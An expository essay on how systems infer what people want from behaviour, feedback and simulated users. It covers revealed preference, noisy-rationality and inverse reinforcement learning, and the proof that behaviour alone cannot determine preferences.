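# Learning what people want and how they will react, from their behaviour and from simulated users

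## What is being learned when a system learns what people want?

User modelling is the branch of computer science that tries to model what a program's users prefer, what they will do next and how they will react to an answer. Recommender systems, which choose the next video, article or product to show each person, have relied on such models since the 1990s. Chatbots rely on them too. Developers train a chatbot partly on people's judgements of its answers, and many now try it out on simulated customers before real ones use it. Nearly all of these models are built from data, and people in the field commonly say that the system "learns what people want".

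Learning what people want can mean at least four things. A system might learn what a person will do or say, what she wants, what she would want on reflection, or what is good for her. Much of the time these agree. Someone with a burst pipe who searches for a plumber will click on a plumber, wants one, would still want one after a night's thought, and is better off once the leak stops. Engineers can and often do ignore the differences in cases like that.

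### One night, four targets

A nurse with an early shift opens a video app at midnight, meaning to watch for ten minutes. At half past one she is still scrolling, and in the morning she regrets it.

What she will do is the easiest of the four to learn, because the app records the right answer seconds after each guess. What she wants depends on her preferences, which here means how she ranks outcomes, whether or not she acts on that ranking. She may prefer being asleep to watching another hour of clips, and know it while she watches. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may be doing what the guest hoped nobody would do, although the same conclusion would probably be right if the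 bowl had held salad.

A system might also try to learn what the nurse would want on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, if she were calm, well informed and made no errors of reasoning. The nurse's view the next morning may not match these preferences, because at six o'clock she is tired and late, and she may underrate how badly she needed an evening off. On calm reflection she might settle on forty minutes. Nobody observes that answer directly, and the encyclopedia says there is no easy way to work out such preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

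What is good for the nurse depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some identify it with material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, others with states of mind such as happiness, and others with the satisfaction of a person's wishes. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends a version of the third view, on which what a well-informed person prefers is largely what is good for them. On the other views, a person can be well informed and still prefer something that is bad for them. The nurse might think clearly, know all the facts and choose her late nights over her health, and she would still be damaging her health.

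Even if the app could predict every swipe without error, and to the second when the nurse would put down her phone, those predictions would not show whether she enjoyed the whole evening or wished at every clip that she would stop, because the same swipes could come from either. If the app could also predict everything she would say, it would predict "just one more" at one in the morning and "never again" at six, but that would not settle which answer to act on.

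Kleinberg and colleagues model this gap mathematically. Their user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and watching it takes time she could spend on something else worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from continuing; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her reflective side. But with probability p the item appeals to her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one regardless. On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) items that she values and p/(1 − p) more that she does not. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. If p is zero, she watches ten items on average, for a net gain of 10 units. If p rises to 0.9, she watches 19 items and her net gain falls to 1. At p = 0.95, she would watch 29 items and end up 9 units worse off, so a user who foresaw this would delete the app.

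Until that day, the company's engagement figures had only improved. The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, and it goes wrong because it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

A model of this kind shows that this can happen, but evidence on how often it does is still thin. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people, most of them undergraduates, for a week and collected ratings of regret after 1,445 social media sessions. The length of a session, which any phone can log, correlated only weakly with regret (0.20). The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent correlated more strongly (0.48). Regret was also higher between midnight and ten in the morning, even after the researchers accounted for night sessions being longer. Participants reported the gap and the regret in the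 same short survey, which may inflate the correlation between them. Still, the result fits *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), a study of smartphone screenshots whose participants felt most regret when they had used the phone without a specific goal. In both studies, regret was related to what people had intended, which a log of swipes does not record.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, using phone data such as the hour and the previous day's screen time. They measured how often the model ranked a regretted session above an unregretted one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.73 for people whose other sessions were in its training data and 0.54 for new people.

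### Policy, reward function, planner

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour use three terms to distinguish some of these things. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action a person will take, or the probability of each possible action. "At twenty to one, after a cooking clip, she swipes on with probability 0.93" is part of the nurse's policy. A *reward function* represents preferences by giving each situation and action a numerical value. In chess, it is simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The nurse's would have to put numbers on a funny clip and on an hour of lost sleep. The *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and it includes her biases and mistakes.

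A person's behaviour shows only their policy, which is how they act in each situation. A nurse who cares little about sleep and acts sensibly on her preferences may swipe in exactly the same way as a nurse who cares a great deal about sleep but has no willpower at midnight. There is a proof that behaviour alone cannot in general distinguish the two.

A program can copy a policy from enough examples of situations and actions, without assuming that the actions were good. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning. The copy is much less useful when the situation changes, so some researchers try to infer the preferences behind the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two research traditions that try to do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest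 taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied so little that past behaviour gave hardly any guide to what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish drivers prefer in a car and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, appeals to engineers for the same reason. The survey's largest example is Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

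Systems that infer what people want from their behaviour usually assume that people act, more or less well, to get what they want. This assumption is safer for route choice than for the nurse, because few people struggle to resist taking a particular road home. Inferring what the nurse wants therefore needs much more care.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

That assumption has a history in economics. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild consumer theory on choices alone, free from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac). Utility is economists' measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone. A shopper who could have had either apples or pears and takes the apples has *revealed* a preference for apples. If her choices are consistent, an economist can assemble them into a full ranking without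 asking her anything. According to Econlib's biographical entry *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, so the method treated choices as evidence of both preferences and welfare.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked both steps. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen observed that these definitions make anyone who chooses consistently, whether egoist or altruist, appear to be maximising their own utility. Sen argued that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there are other ways to find out what people prefer, such as asking them, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, with the chooser's own welfare only one of them. Sen described a person whose single ranking has to represent their interests, their welfare,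 their idea of what should be done and their actual choices, and wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

People's choices can differ from their preferences for reasons other than weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. She likes apples just as much in both cases, but a program given only her choices would classify them as inconsistent.

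Some economists accept all this but reply that they use "preference" merely as a summary of how someone chooses, so choice and preference cannot diverge. This definition is a problem for anyone who wants to build something helpful. If the nurse's preference for another clip is just the fact that she watches it, then the preference gives no reason to show it to her.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to their interests. Among 698 news readers in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the category a reader clicked on most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, but on average only about a fifth of the categories in a reader's stated interests or clicks appeared in both. People leave out some interests when they describe themselves, and circumstances lead them to read articles on topics in which they have no lasting interest.

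### What a system might aim at

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six candidates for what an AI system should serve. To illustrate them, suppose the nurse says to an assistant on her phone, "Play me something."

- *Instructions.* The assistant does what she literally said, and anything at all will do. Gabriel's warning is a game-playing program that circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.
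- *Expressed intentions.* It does what she meant, perhaps ten minutes of something soothing. Intentions can themselves be misinformed or harmful.
- *Revealed preferences.* It keeps playing, because on other nights she kept watching. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, that some preferences are about controlling or hurting others, and that people who have had little learn to want little. Choices also provide scant evidence about rare situations, such as emergencies.
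- *Informed or ideal preferences.* It does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Somebody must now correct the observed preferences, and a rational, informed person can still want something terrible.
- *Interests.* It does what is objectively best for her, which may mean suggesting bed. Her interests may still conflict with other people's claims.
- *Values.* It does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this. The patients on tomorrow's ward now count as well. The difficulty is whose values to use and who decides.

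Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, and concludes that no amount of data about what people do or believe settles what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. But the nurse returns to her video app every night, so return visits may not show that a product is useful. Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", which largely leaves that judgement to them.

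### Behaviour, feedback, simulation

Developers get evidence about people from three sources and use it to *train* a system, *test* it, and *adapt* it to one user while it runs.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, since people produce it anyway. Recommenders learn from clicks and viewing times, as the route-finder in Google Maps learned from trips. Developers also use behaviour to test products, by giving two versions to different users and comparing what they do. A system can also use one person's behaviour to adapt to her, but it must then determine which parts of the record still apply. For example, someone who watched wedding videos because her sister was getting married may never want to see another. The scoring guide for *ClawRec* (2026), a recommender that adapts to individual users, reserves top marks for profiles that distinguish stable preferences from short-lived needs.

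Feedback is what people convey about a system's results, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or an irritated rewording of the same question. Chatbot developers use ratings to train a *reward model*, which scores an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They also use ratings to compare versions of the chatbot. Within a conversation, a chatbot can adjust its answers when the user complains.

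A system can learn a good deal more about what people want by asking them as well as observing their behaviour. MovieLens, a film-rating site, invited its members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 551 of these guesses with ratings that the same people entered at least a day later. The guesses correlated 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. But members ignored 98.8% of the invitations. The recommenders were also about as good as the members at ranking one person's films, and they did as well or better on old, heavily rated films. The comparison also covers only films that people went on to rate, and people mostly watch what they expect to like.

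A *user simulator* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the user's side of an interaction in place of a real person. For example, it might ask for a refund, misunderstand the reply and lose patience. Developers use simulators mainly to test a system on thousands of conversations before release, and also to generate conversations for training. In principle, a system could also use one to adapt to its user, by trying several answers on a simulation of that user before giving one. Simulated users respond quickly and can answer many surveys without fatigue. But they are themselves models of people, so whatever their makers got wrong about people carries over into the test.

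Two questions apply to all of these models. The first is how accurate they are, and at which of the four targets. A correlation with later film ratings measures something closer to enjoyment than a count of clicks does, but neither measures what is good for people. The second is whether some facts about a person could not be learned even from unlimited data. Philosophers have long asked a version of this question about human beings, who also have to judge one another from words and behaviour alone.

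## How can preferences be worked out from observed behaviour?

A commuter can drive to work on a motorway with a €3 toll or on a free road that takes ten minutes longer. She uses each about half the time, which suggests that saving ten minutes is worth about €3 to her. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of reasoning for problems with too many options to work through by hand.

One method starts with a model of the world and a record of what someone did. The model lists the situations a person can be in (called states), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. For a driver, the states are stretches of road and the actions are turns. A program then guesses a reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as minutes, tolls and hills, and computes how someone with that reward function would behave. It compares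 this prediction with the record and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer, repeating the process until further adjustments no longer help.

In the maximum-entropy version that Rawat and Rust describe, the program compares the predicted total for each feature with the total from real drivers. If the guessed weights predict that drivers will pay more in tolls than they actually do, the program makes tolls count more heavily against a route.

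### From values to choices

The prediction step needs a rule that turns values into behaviour. If people always took the best option, a single trip on the free road would rule out every reward function that favours the motorway. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value to her of taking that action, including what she can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every action b that she could take, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

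Suppose ten minutes are worth 2 units to the commuter, β is 1, and the program starts by guessing that she does not mind tolls. The formula then predicts that she takes the motorway on 88% of trips and pays an average of €2.64 per trip in tolls, but she actually pays €1.50. The program increases the weight it gives each euro in proportion to the difference. With a modest step size, the predicted share of motorway trips falls to 79%, then 69%, then 61%, and eventually settles at 50%. Each euro then has a weight of 0.67 units, so the toll cancels out the ten minutes saved.

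Most behaviour is a sequence of choices, and a turn that looks good now may lead into a traffic jam. The smoothed Bellman equation, a variant of an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, accounts for this:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is a possible next state, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. V(s′) is the value of that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. In Bellman's original equation, V is the value of the best action. The smoothed V is slightly higher. With β = 1 and two actions worth 2 and 1, it is 2.31 rather than 2. Q and V depend on each other, so the program starts with rough values and recomputes them until they stop changing. It repeats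 this each time it changes the estimate of the reward function, so the method needs a lot of computation on large problems.

### Coffee on 73 mornings

Someone who chooses between coffee and tea every morning picks coffee 73 times out of 100. With two options, the noisy-rationality formula makes the logarithm of the odds equal to the rationality parameter, β, times the difference in value. The odds of choosing coffee are 73 to 27, and their logarithm is 0.99, so β times the difference in value is about 1.

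The gap could be 10 and β 0.1, which would mean she cares a great deal about coffee but chooses erratically. Or the gap could be 0.1 and β 10, which would mean she hardly cares but acts very precisely on her slight preference. Both pairs predict coffee on 73 mornings in a hundred, because the product is 1 in each case. Watching her for longer would give a better estimate of the product but would not separate the gap from β. The margin of error on the product would shrink from about 0.44 either way after a hundred mornings to about 0.04 after ten thousand.

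*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where multiplying the players' rewards and their noise by the same positive number leaves their behaviour unchanged. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), any claim about the right amount of noise is therefore "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". ("Boltzmann rationality" is another name for noisy rationality.) In the commuter's case, the 2 units for ten minutes were an arbitrary choice of scale.

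Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. A café deciding how much coffee to buy can use the 73% directly. An assistant deciding whether to cross town for coffee when the kitchen has run out needs to know how strongly she prefers it. Comparing the strengths of one person's preferences is safer. If she picks coffee over water 95 times out of 100, the logarithm of the odds is 2.9, so her preference for coffee over water is about three times as strong as her preference for coffee over tea. That holds only if β is the same for both choices, and people may take more care over some choices than others.

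The formula also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. If a second brand of coffee appears that tastes exactly like the first, the formula predicts that tea falls from 27% of mornings to 16%, but a real coffee drinker would probably divide her coffee mornings between the two brands. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* shows that several independent sets of axioms lead to this formula. For cases like this one, it also describes an alternative that groups similar options and applies the formula within each group.

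### Economists' hidden reasons

Economists reached nearly the same mathematics without assuming that people choose noisily. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who choose repeatedly among separate options, such as keeping a car or replacing it. In these models, a person always takes the best option, but part of each option's value is visible only to her. An observer might not know, for example, that she wants tea one morning because she has a sore throat. If the hidden parts are independent of one another and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the observer will see exactly the proportions of choices that the noisy-rationality formula gives. Daniel McFadden worked this out for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

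In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues started from a different principle, that a model should not assume more structure than the data require. They looked for the most random policy that still matched the observed totals of each feature in people's behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that this leads to the same choice formula and smoothed Bellman equation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also treats the two approaches as one mathematical problem, and warns against reading too much into a good fit. A program can reproduce any observed choice probabilities perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, but those rewards only restate the behaviour.

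Both interpretations fit the same record of choices, but which one is right still matters to anyone who wants to help the coffee drinker. Let β be 1, so that coffee is worth 1 on average and tea 0. If her 27 tea mornings are slips, she gets an average of 0.73 per morning, and an assistant that always makes coffee would raise this to 1. If she had a good reason for tea on each of those mornings, choosing for herself gives her an average of 1.31, the value of V in the smoothed equation, and the same assistant would lower this to 1.

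Economists mainly want to predict what untried policies would do and who would gain from them. The study of Danish car taxes, for example, found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, increase tax revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Machine learning researchers mostly want a reward function to train a machine, because it is hard to write one by hand for a task such as driving or cleaning a table. They tend to use neural networks and approximate solutions, which can handle much larger problems than economists' traditional methods.

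Both aims depend on the inferred rewards staying correct when circumstances change, and there is some evidence that they can. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot and then tested it with two legs disabled. A version trained to imitate a demonstrator failed completely, but one trained on rewards inferred from the same kind of demonstrations developed a new crawling gait.

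### Two hundred million road segments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The study fitted a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers to 110 million trips on a network of about 200 million road segments. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

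The researchers inferred rewards instead of copying drivers' behaviour because a policy for driving to the airport is useless for driving to the beach, so copying would require a separate policy for every destination. A reward function needs only a value for each permitted move from one road segment to the next. The company can compute these values once, store them, and use an ordinary route-finding program to find routes to any destination.

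The gain of 16 to 24% reported in Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* is relative, and it counts only trips in which the traveller took exactly the suggested route. The previous method chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Its suggestions exactly matched 43% of driving trips worldwide, and the new model's matched 50%. In the test cities, the rate for mopeds and scooters rose from 45% to 56%, but the researchers had no worldwide data on them. This is a large improvement for a product with so many users, though half of driving trips still differed somewhere from the suggested route.

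Most of the gain came from giving each stretch of road its own adjustable value. In the test cities, a simple reward function based on general features matched 46% of car trips, and the full model matched 50%. The new learning algorithm was only about a quarter of a percentage point better than the next-best one.

Some of these individual values have little to do with preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers went through it anyway, and the program fitted their behaviour by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This reward made up for the map's error, which was useful for suggesting routes but would be misleading as a description of what drivers like. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the app's own suggestions may have influenced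 the routes it learned from.

The researchers also compared assumptions about how drivers plan. The most accurate version assumed that drivers choose noisily among all possible routes for the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. The researchers suggest that real drivers may similarly consider nearby options in detail and approximate the rest.

### A walker, a café and a doughnut shop

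Noisy rationality works reasonably well when people's mistakes are random, because they partly cancel out. But many mistakes go the same way each time, like the nurse's late nights. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

Their main example is a walker, Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path. The path passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. They explain this with hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 16. At the start, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, so the doughnut counts for 2 and the café for 2.3, and Alice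 heads for the café. When she is one step from the shop, the doughnut counts for 5 and the café, now three steps away, for 4. Alice is what economists call naive, because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Another walker, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To infer preferences from such walks, the researchers' program tries many combinations of how much the walker values each place, what she believes about which places are open, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how noisily she chooses. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination and weights the result by how plausible that combination was beforehand. Alice's path alone has two main explanations. Either she chooses very noisily, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut,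 but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

The fuller model differs most clearly from a noisily rational one, which allows only for random mistakes, when the same person is observed on three walks. She ends up at the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once. The noisily rational model implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the detour was a mistake. The fuller model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because someone who goes out of her way to avoid a doughnut shop is probably trying to resist doughnuts.

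False beliefs make preferences harder to infer. If Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew, people mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The three explanations they gave most often were also the three the model rated highest.

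It is less clear how much this supports the method. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The walkers were also figures on a grid with no real preferences, so the experiments could test only whether the program agreed with human observers. The researchers call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

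When it is clear enough what people want, researchers can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players serve to win the game, then inferred what the players believed about their chances from where they aimed. It concluded that distorted beliefs made their serving suboptimal.

A program of this kind can find only the biases its designers thought to include, and people have many at once. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the relation between behaviour and rewards directly from examples, without a separate model of each bias. This requires examples in which the rewards are already known.

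Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to infer preferences without modelling why people make mistakes. They point out that the usual fitting methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is not what serves them best. Their method takes the behaviour of several imperfect people and a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. It discards every reward function under which anyone would exceed their limit. Each additional person can only narrow the remaining set, and under some conditions the set closes in on the true reward function even if nobody in the data behaves well. However, a limit that is too strict could exclude the true reward function. The set can also contain useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues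 add criteria for choosing among the candidates.

### People who are still finding out

All these methods assume that a person already knows her preferences and acts on them, however badly. Someone who has just joined a film service may not yet know whether she likes thrillers. Her early choices are partly experiments, and a program that counts them as evidence of settled taste will get her preferences wrong.

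In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study mathematically how to infer a learner's preferences from her behaviour. An observer sees what the learner does but not how much she enjoys it, and has to estimate her preferences while she is still learning. The results depend on what the observer can assume about how she learns.

One possible assumption is that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero, where regret is the total reward she has lost by not always taking the best action. The observer can then find her best action simply by guessing that it is whatever she did last. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and she faces the same choice every time, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than her own.

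But this assumption cannot guarantee anything about the rest of her preferences. If she watches a thriller every night from the start, she may like only thrillers or like every genre equally, and she has no regret in either case. The observer's error about her full preferences can therefore keep growing at the same rate for as long as she watches.

The researchers get a stronger result by assuming she chooses noisily according to her current estimates of how much she likes each option, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then count how often she picks each option, take logarithms and divide by β. For the coffee drinker with β = 1, this gives estimates of 0.5 for coffee and −0.5 for tea. If her total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. A version of the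 result also holds when her actions change the situation she faces next.

This works because a noisy learner keeps returning to options she likes less, and the observer can infer how much less she likes them from how often she picks them. Someone who always picked her favourite would be harder to learn from. The guarantee requires the observer to know β and to assume that the values add up to a fixed total. It holds only once the learner has tried every option, and it weakens the less often she picks her least-chosen option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this on people, and they list models of learners with more human limitations as future work.

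The assumption that her estimates approach the truth may also be wrong. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper with a theory and an experiment, argues that people never learn their preferences for some goods, because trying something new means giving up something they already know they like. This is more likely when people are impatient or poor, and when the goods are rare, expensive or unappealing at first. Their choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best. A viewer who wrongly expects to hate subtitled films may never watch one, and an observer who waits for her habits to stabilise before drawing conclusions will make the same mistake.

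## What can behaviour alone never settle?

A waiter offers chocolate cake to a woman on a diet, and she takes a slice. An observer cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she really wanted it, even knowing what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Her behaviour is compatible with any preferences, depending on what the observer assumes about how she makes decisions.

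### Milder ambiguities

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer. Researchers had long known that reward functions are not fully identifiable from behaviour, but the ambiguities they knew about were mostly manageable.

One thing behaviour alone can never settle is the scale of the rewards, which the coffee drinker's choices left open. Doubling every reward keeps her options in the same order, even when the options are gambles, so an assistant choosing for her doesn't need to know the scale.

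Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen too little. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of someone who moves from A to B, either because she likes B or because she dislikes A. Offering her a third place, C, would help tell these apart, since someone who only wanted to leave A has no reason to prefer B to C. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer could remove this kind of ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational person in a wide enough range of environments.

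Rewards can also be shifted in time without changing behaviour, which researchers call potential shaping. Suppose a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward function adds 9 units when a person enters the kitchen and subtracts 10 when she leaves on the next step. When she enters, the later loss of 10 counts as 9, so the two cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. (If she stays longer, a penalty of 1 unit per step keeps the total at zero.) *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that such rewards and penalties never affect how much better one policy is than another, as long as the environment and how much the person discounts later rewards stay the same.

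### Any preferences fit any behaviour

These results assume that the planner is known and that the person chooses perfectly, apart from any random slips. If the observer knows neither the planner nor what the person wants, even eating one slice of cake can be explained in very different ways.

| What she wants | Reward for taking / refusing cake | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
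| Cake | 1 / 0 | She picks the best option | Offering her cake |
| To avoid cake | 0 / 1 | She always picks the worst option | Keeping cake away |
| Nothing | 0 / 0 | She takes cake by reflex | Nothing makes a difference |
| To lose weight | 0 / 1 | She is weak-willed when cake is in front of her | Keeping cake away |

Suppose the observer also finds that she never buys cake at the supermarket. Weakness of will explains this easily, because she can resist a cake that she would have to take home first. Someone who believes that she wants cake and chooses well must now add that she wants it in restaurants but not from shops. That sounds contrived, but a reward function can give a different value to every action in every situation, so such an addition is always possible. Asking her doesn't settle the matter either, because saying "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is another action, and she may say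 it only because she wants to say it.

Let R be a reward function, π a policy, and p a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. If the dieter takes the cake by reflex, for example, she would take it whether she wanted world peace or a second dessert.

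Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial and see the theorem as an instance of an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume held that we cannot conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise.

The problem arises even with ordinary planners. Slips and hidden reasons are the two standard explanations of the coffee drinker's tea mornings. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that any given sequence of situations and actions has the same probability under both, so observing more mornings would never show which is right.

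### How costly a wrong guess can be

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants might try to limit the worst-case loss. Suppose it must decide whether to order cake for the dieter, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If she values having cake at 1 and not having it at −1, failing to order leaves her 2 worse off, the largest possible loss. If her values are the other way round, ordering leaves her 2 worse off. Deciding by coin toss gives an expected loss of 1 in both cases, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

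Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret, the reward it loses for the person by not acting optimally, is at least half of the worst regret possible. To see why, consider the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst possible totals, along with its opposite. The assistant's regret is the best total minus its own under the original function, and its own total minus the worst under the opposite, with all totals measured by the original. The two regrets add up to the gap, which is the worst regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the person's behaviour cannot rule out either reward function.

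*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to personal archives. If two possible people would leave the same archive but want different things done, a method that relies on the archive alone must be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however long the archive is.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The trouble with saying that the dieter wants cake in restaurants but not from shops seems to be that a simpler explanation exists. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

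Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the dieter would do is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that fit her also reproduce her behaviour, so together they can't be much shorter than that. But three *degenerate* pairs, which explain nothing, are hardly any longer:

- All her rewards are zero, and her planner simply runs the million-character program.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing what the program would do and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
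- She gets −1 for doing what the program would do and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They describe a woman who cares about nothing, one who has never made a mistake, and one who has only ever made mistakes. None of these descriptions needs a special clause about supermarkets, because the program already covers what she does there.

Even if we could exclude these pairs, another problem would remain. Suppose that she wants to lose weight and is weak-willed. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. In symbols, we define −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few characters, but she now wants the opposite of everything she wanted before.

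Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the degenerate pair in which all rewards are zero, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann find that versions of the degenerate pairs remain even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that mixtures would replace them, using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

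### How strong is the argument?

A program's length depends on the language it uses, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little space. Even a small difference in length can matter a great deal, because a common way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability with each additional bit. A reversed pair that is 10 bits longer would then be about a thousand times less probable. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, made the related complaint that the draft set no upper limit on these differences in length.

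This gap is real but not very reassuring. The reversed pair could be the shorter one in a language whose basic search command finds the smallest value instead of the largest. Whether the dieter wants to lose or gain weight surely can't depend on the choice of language.

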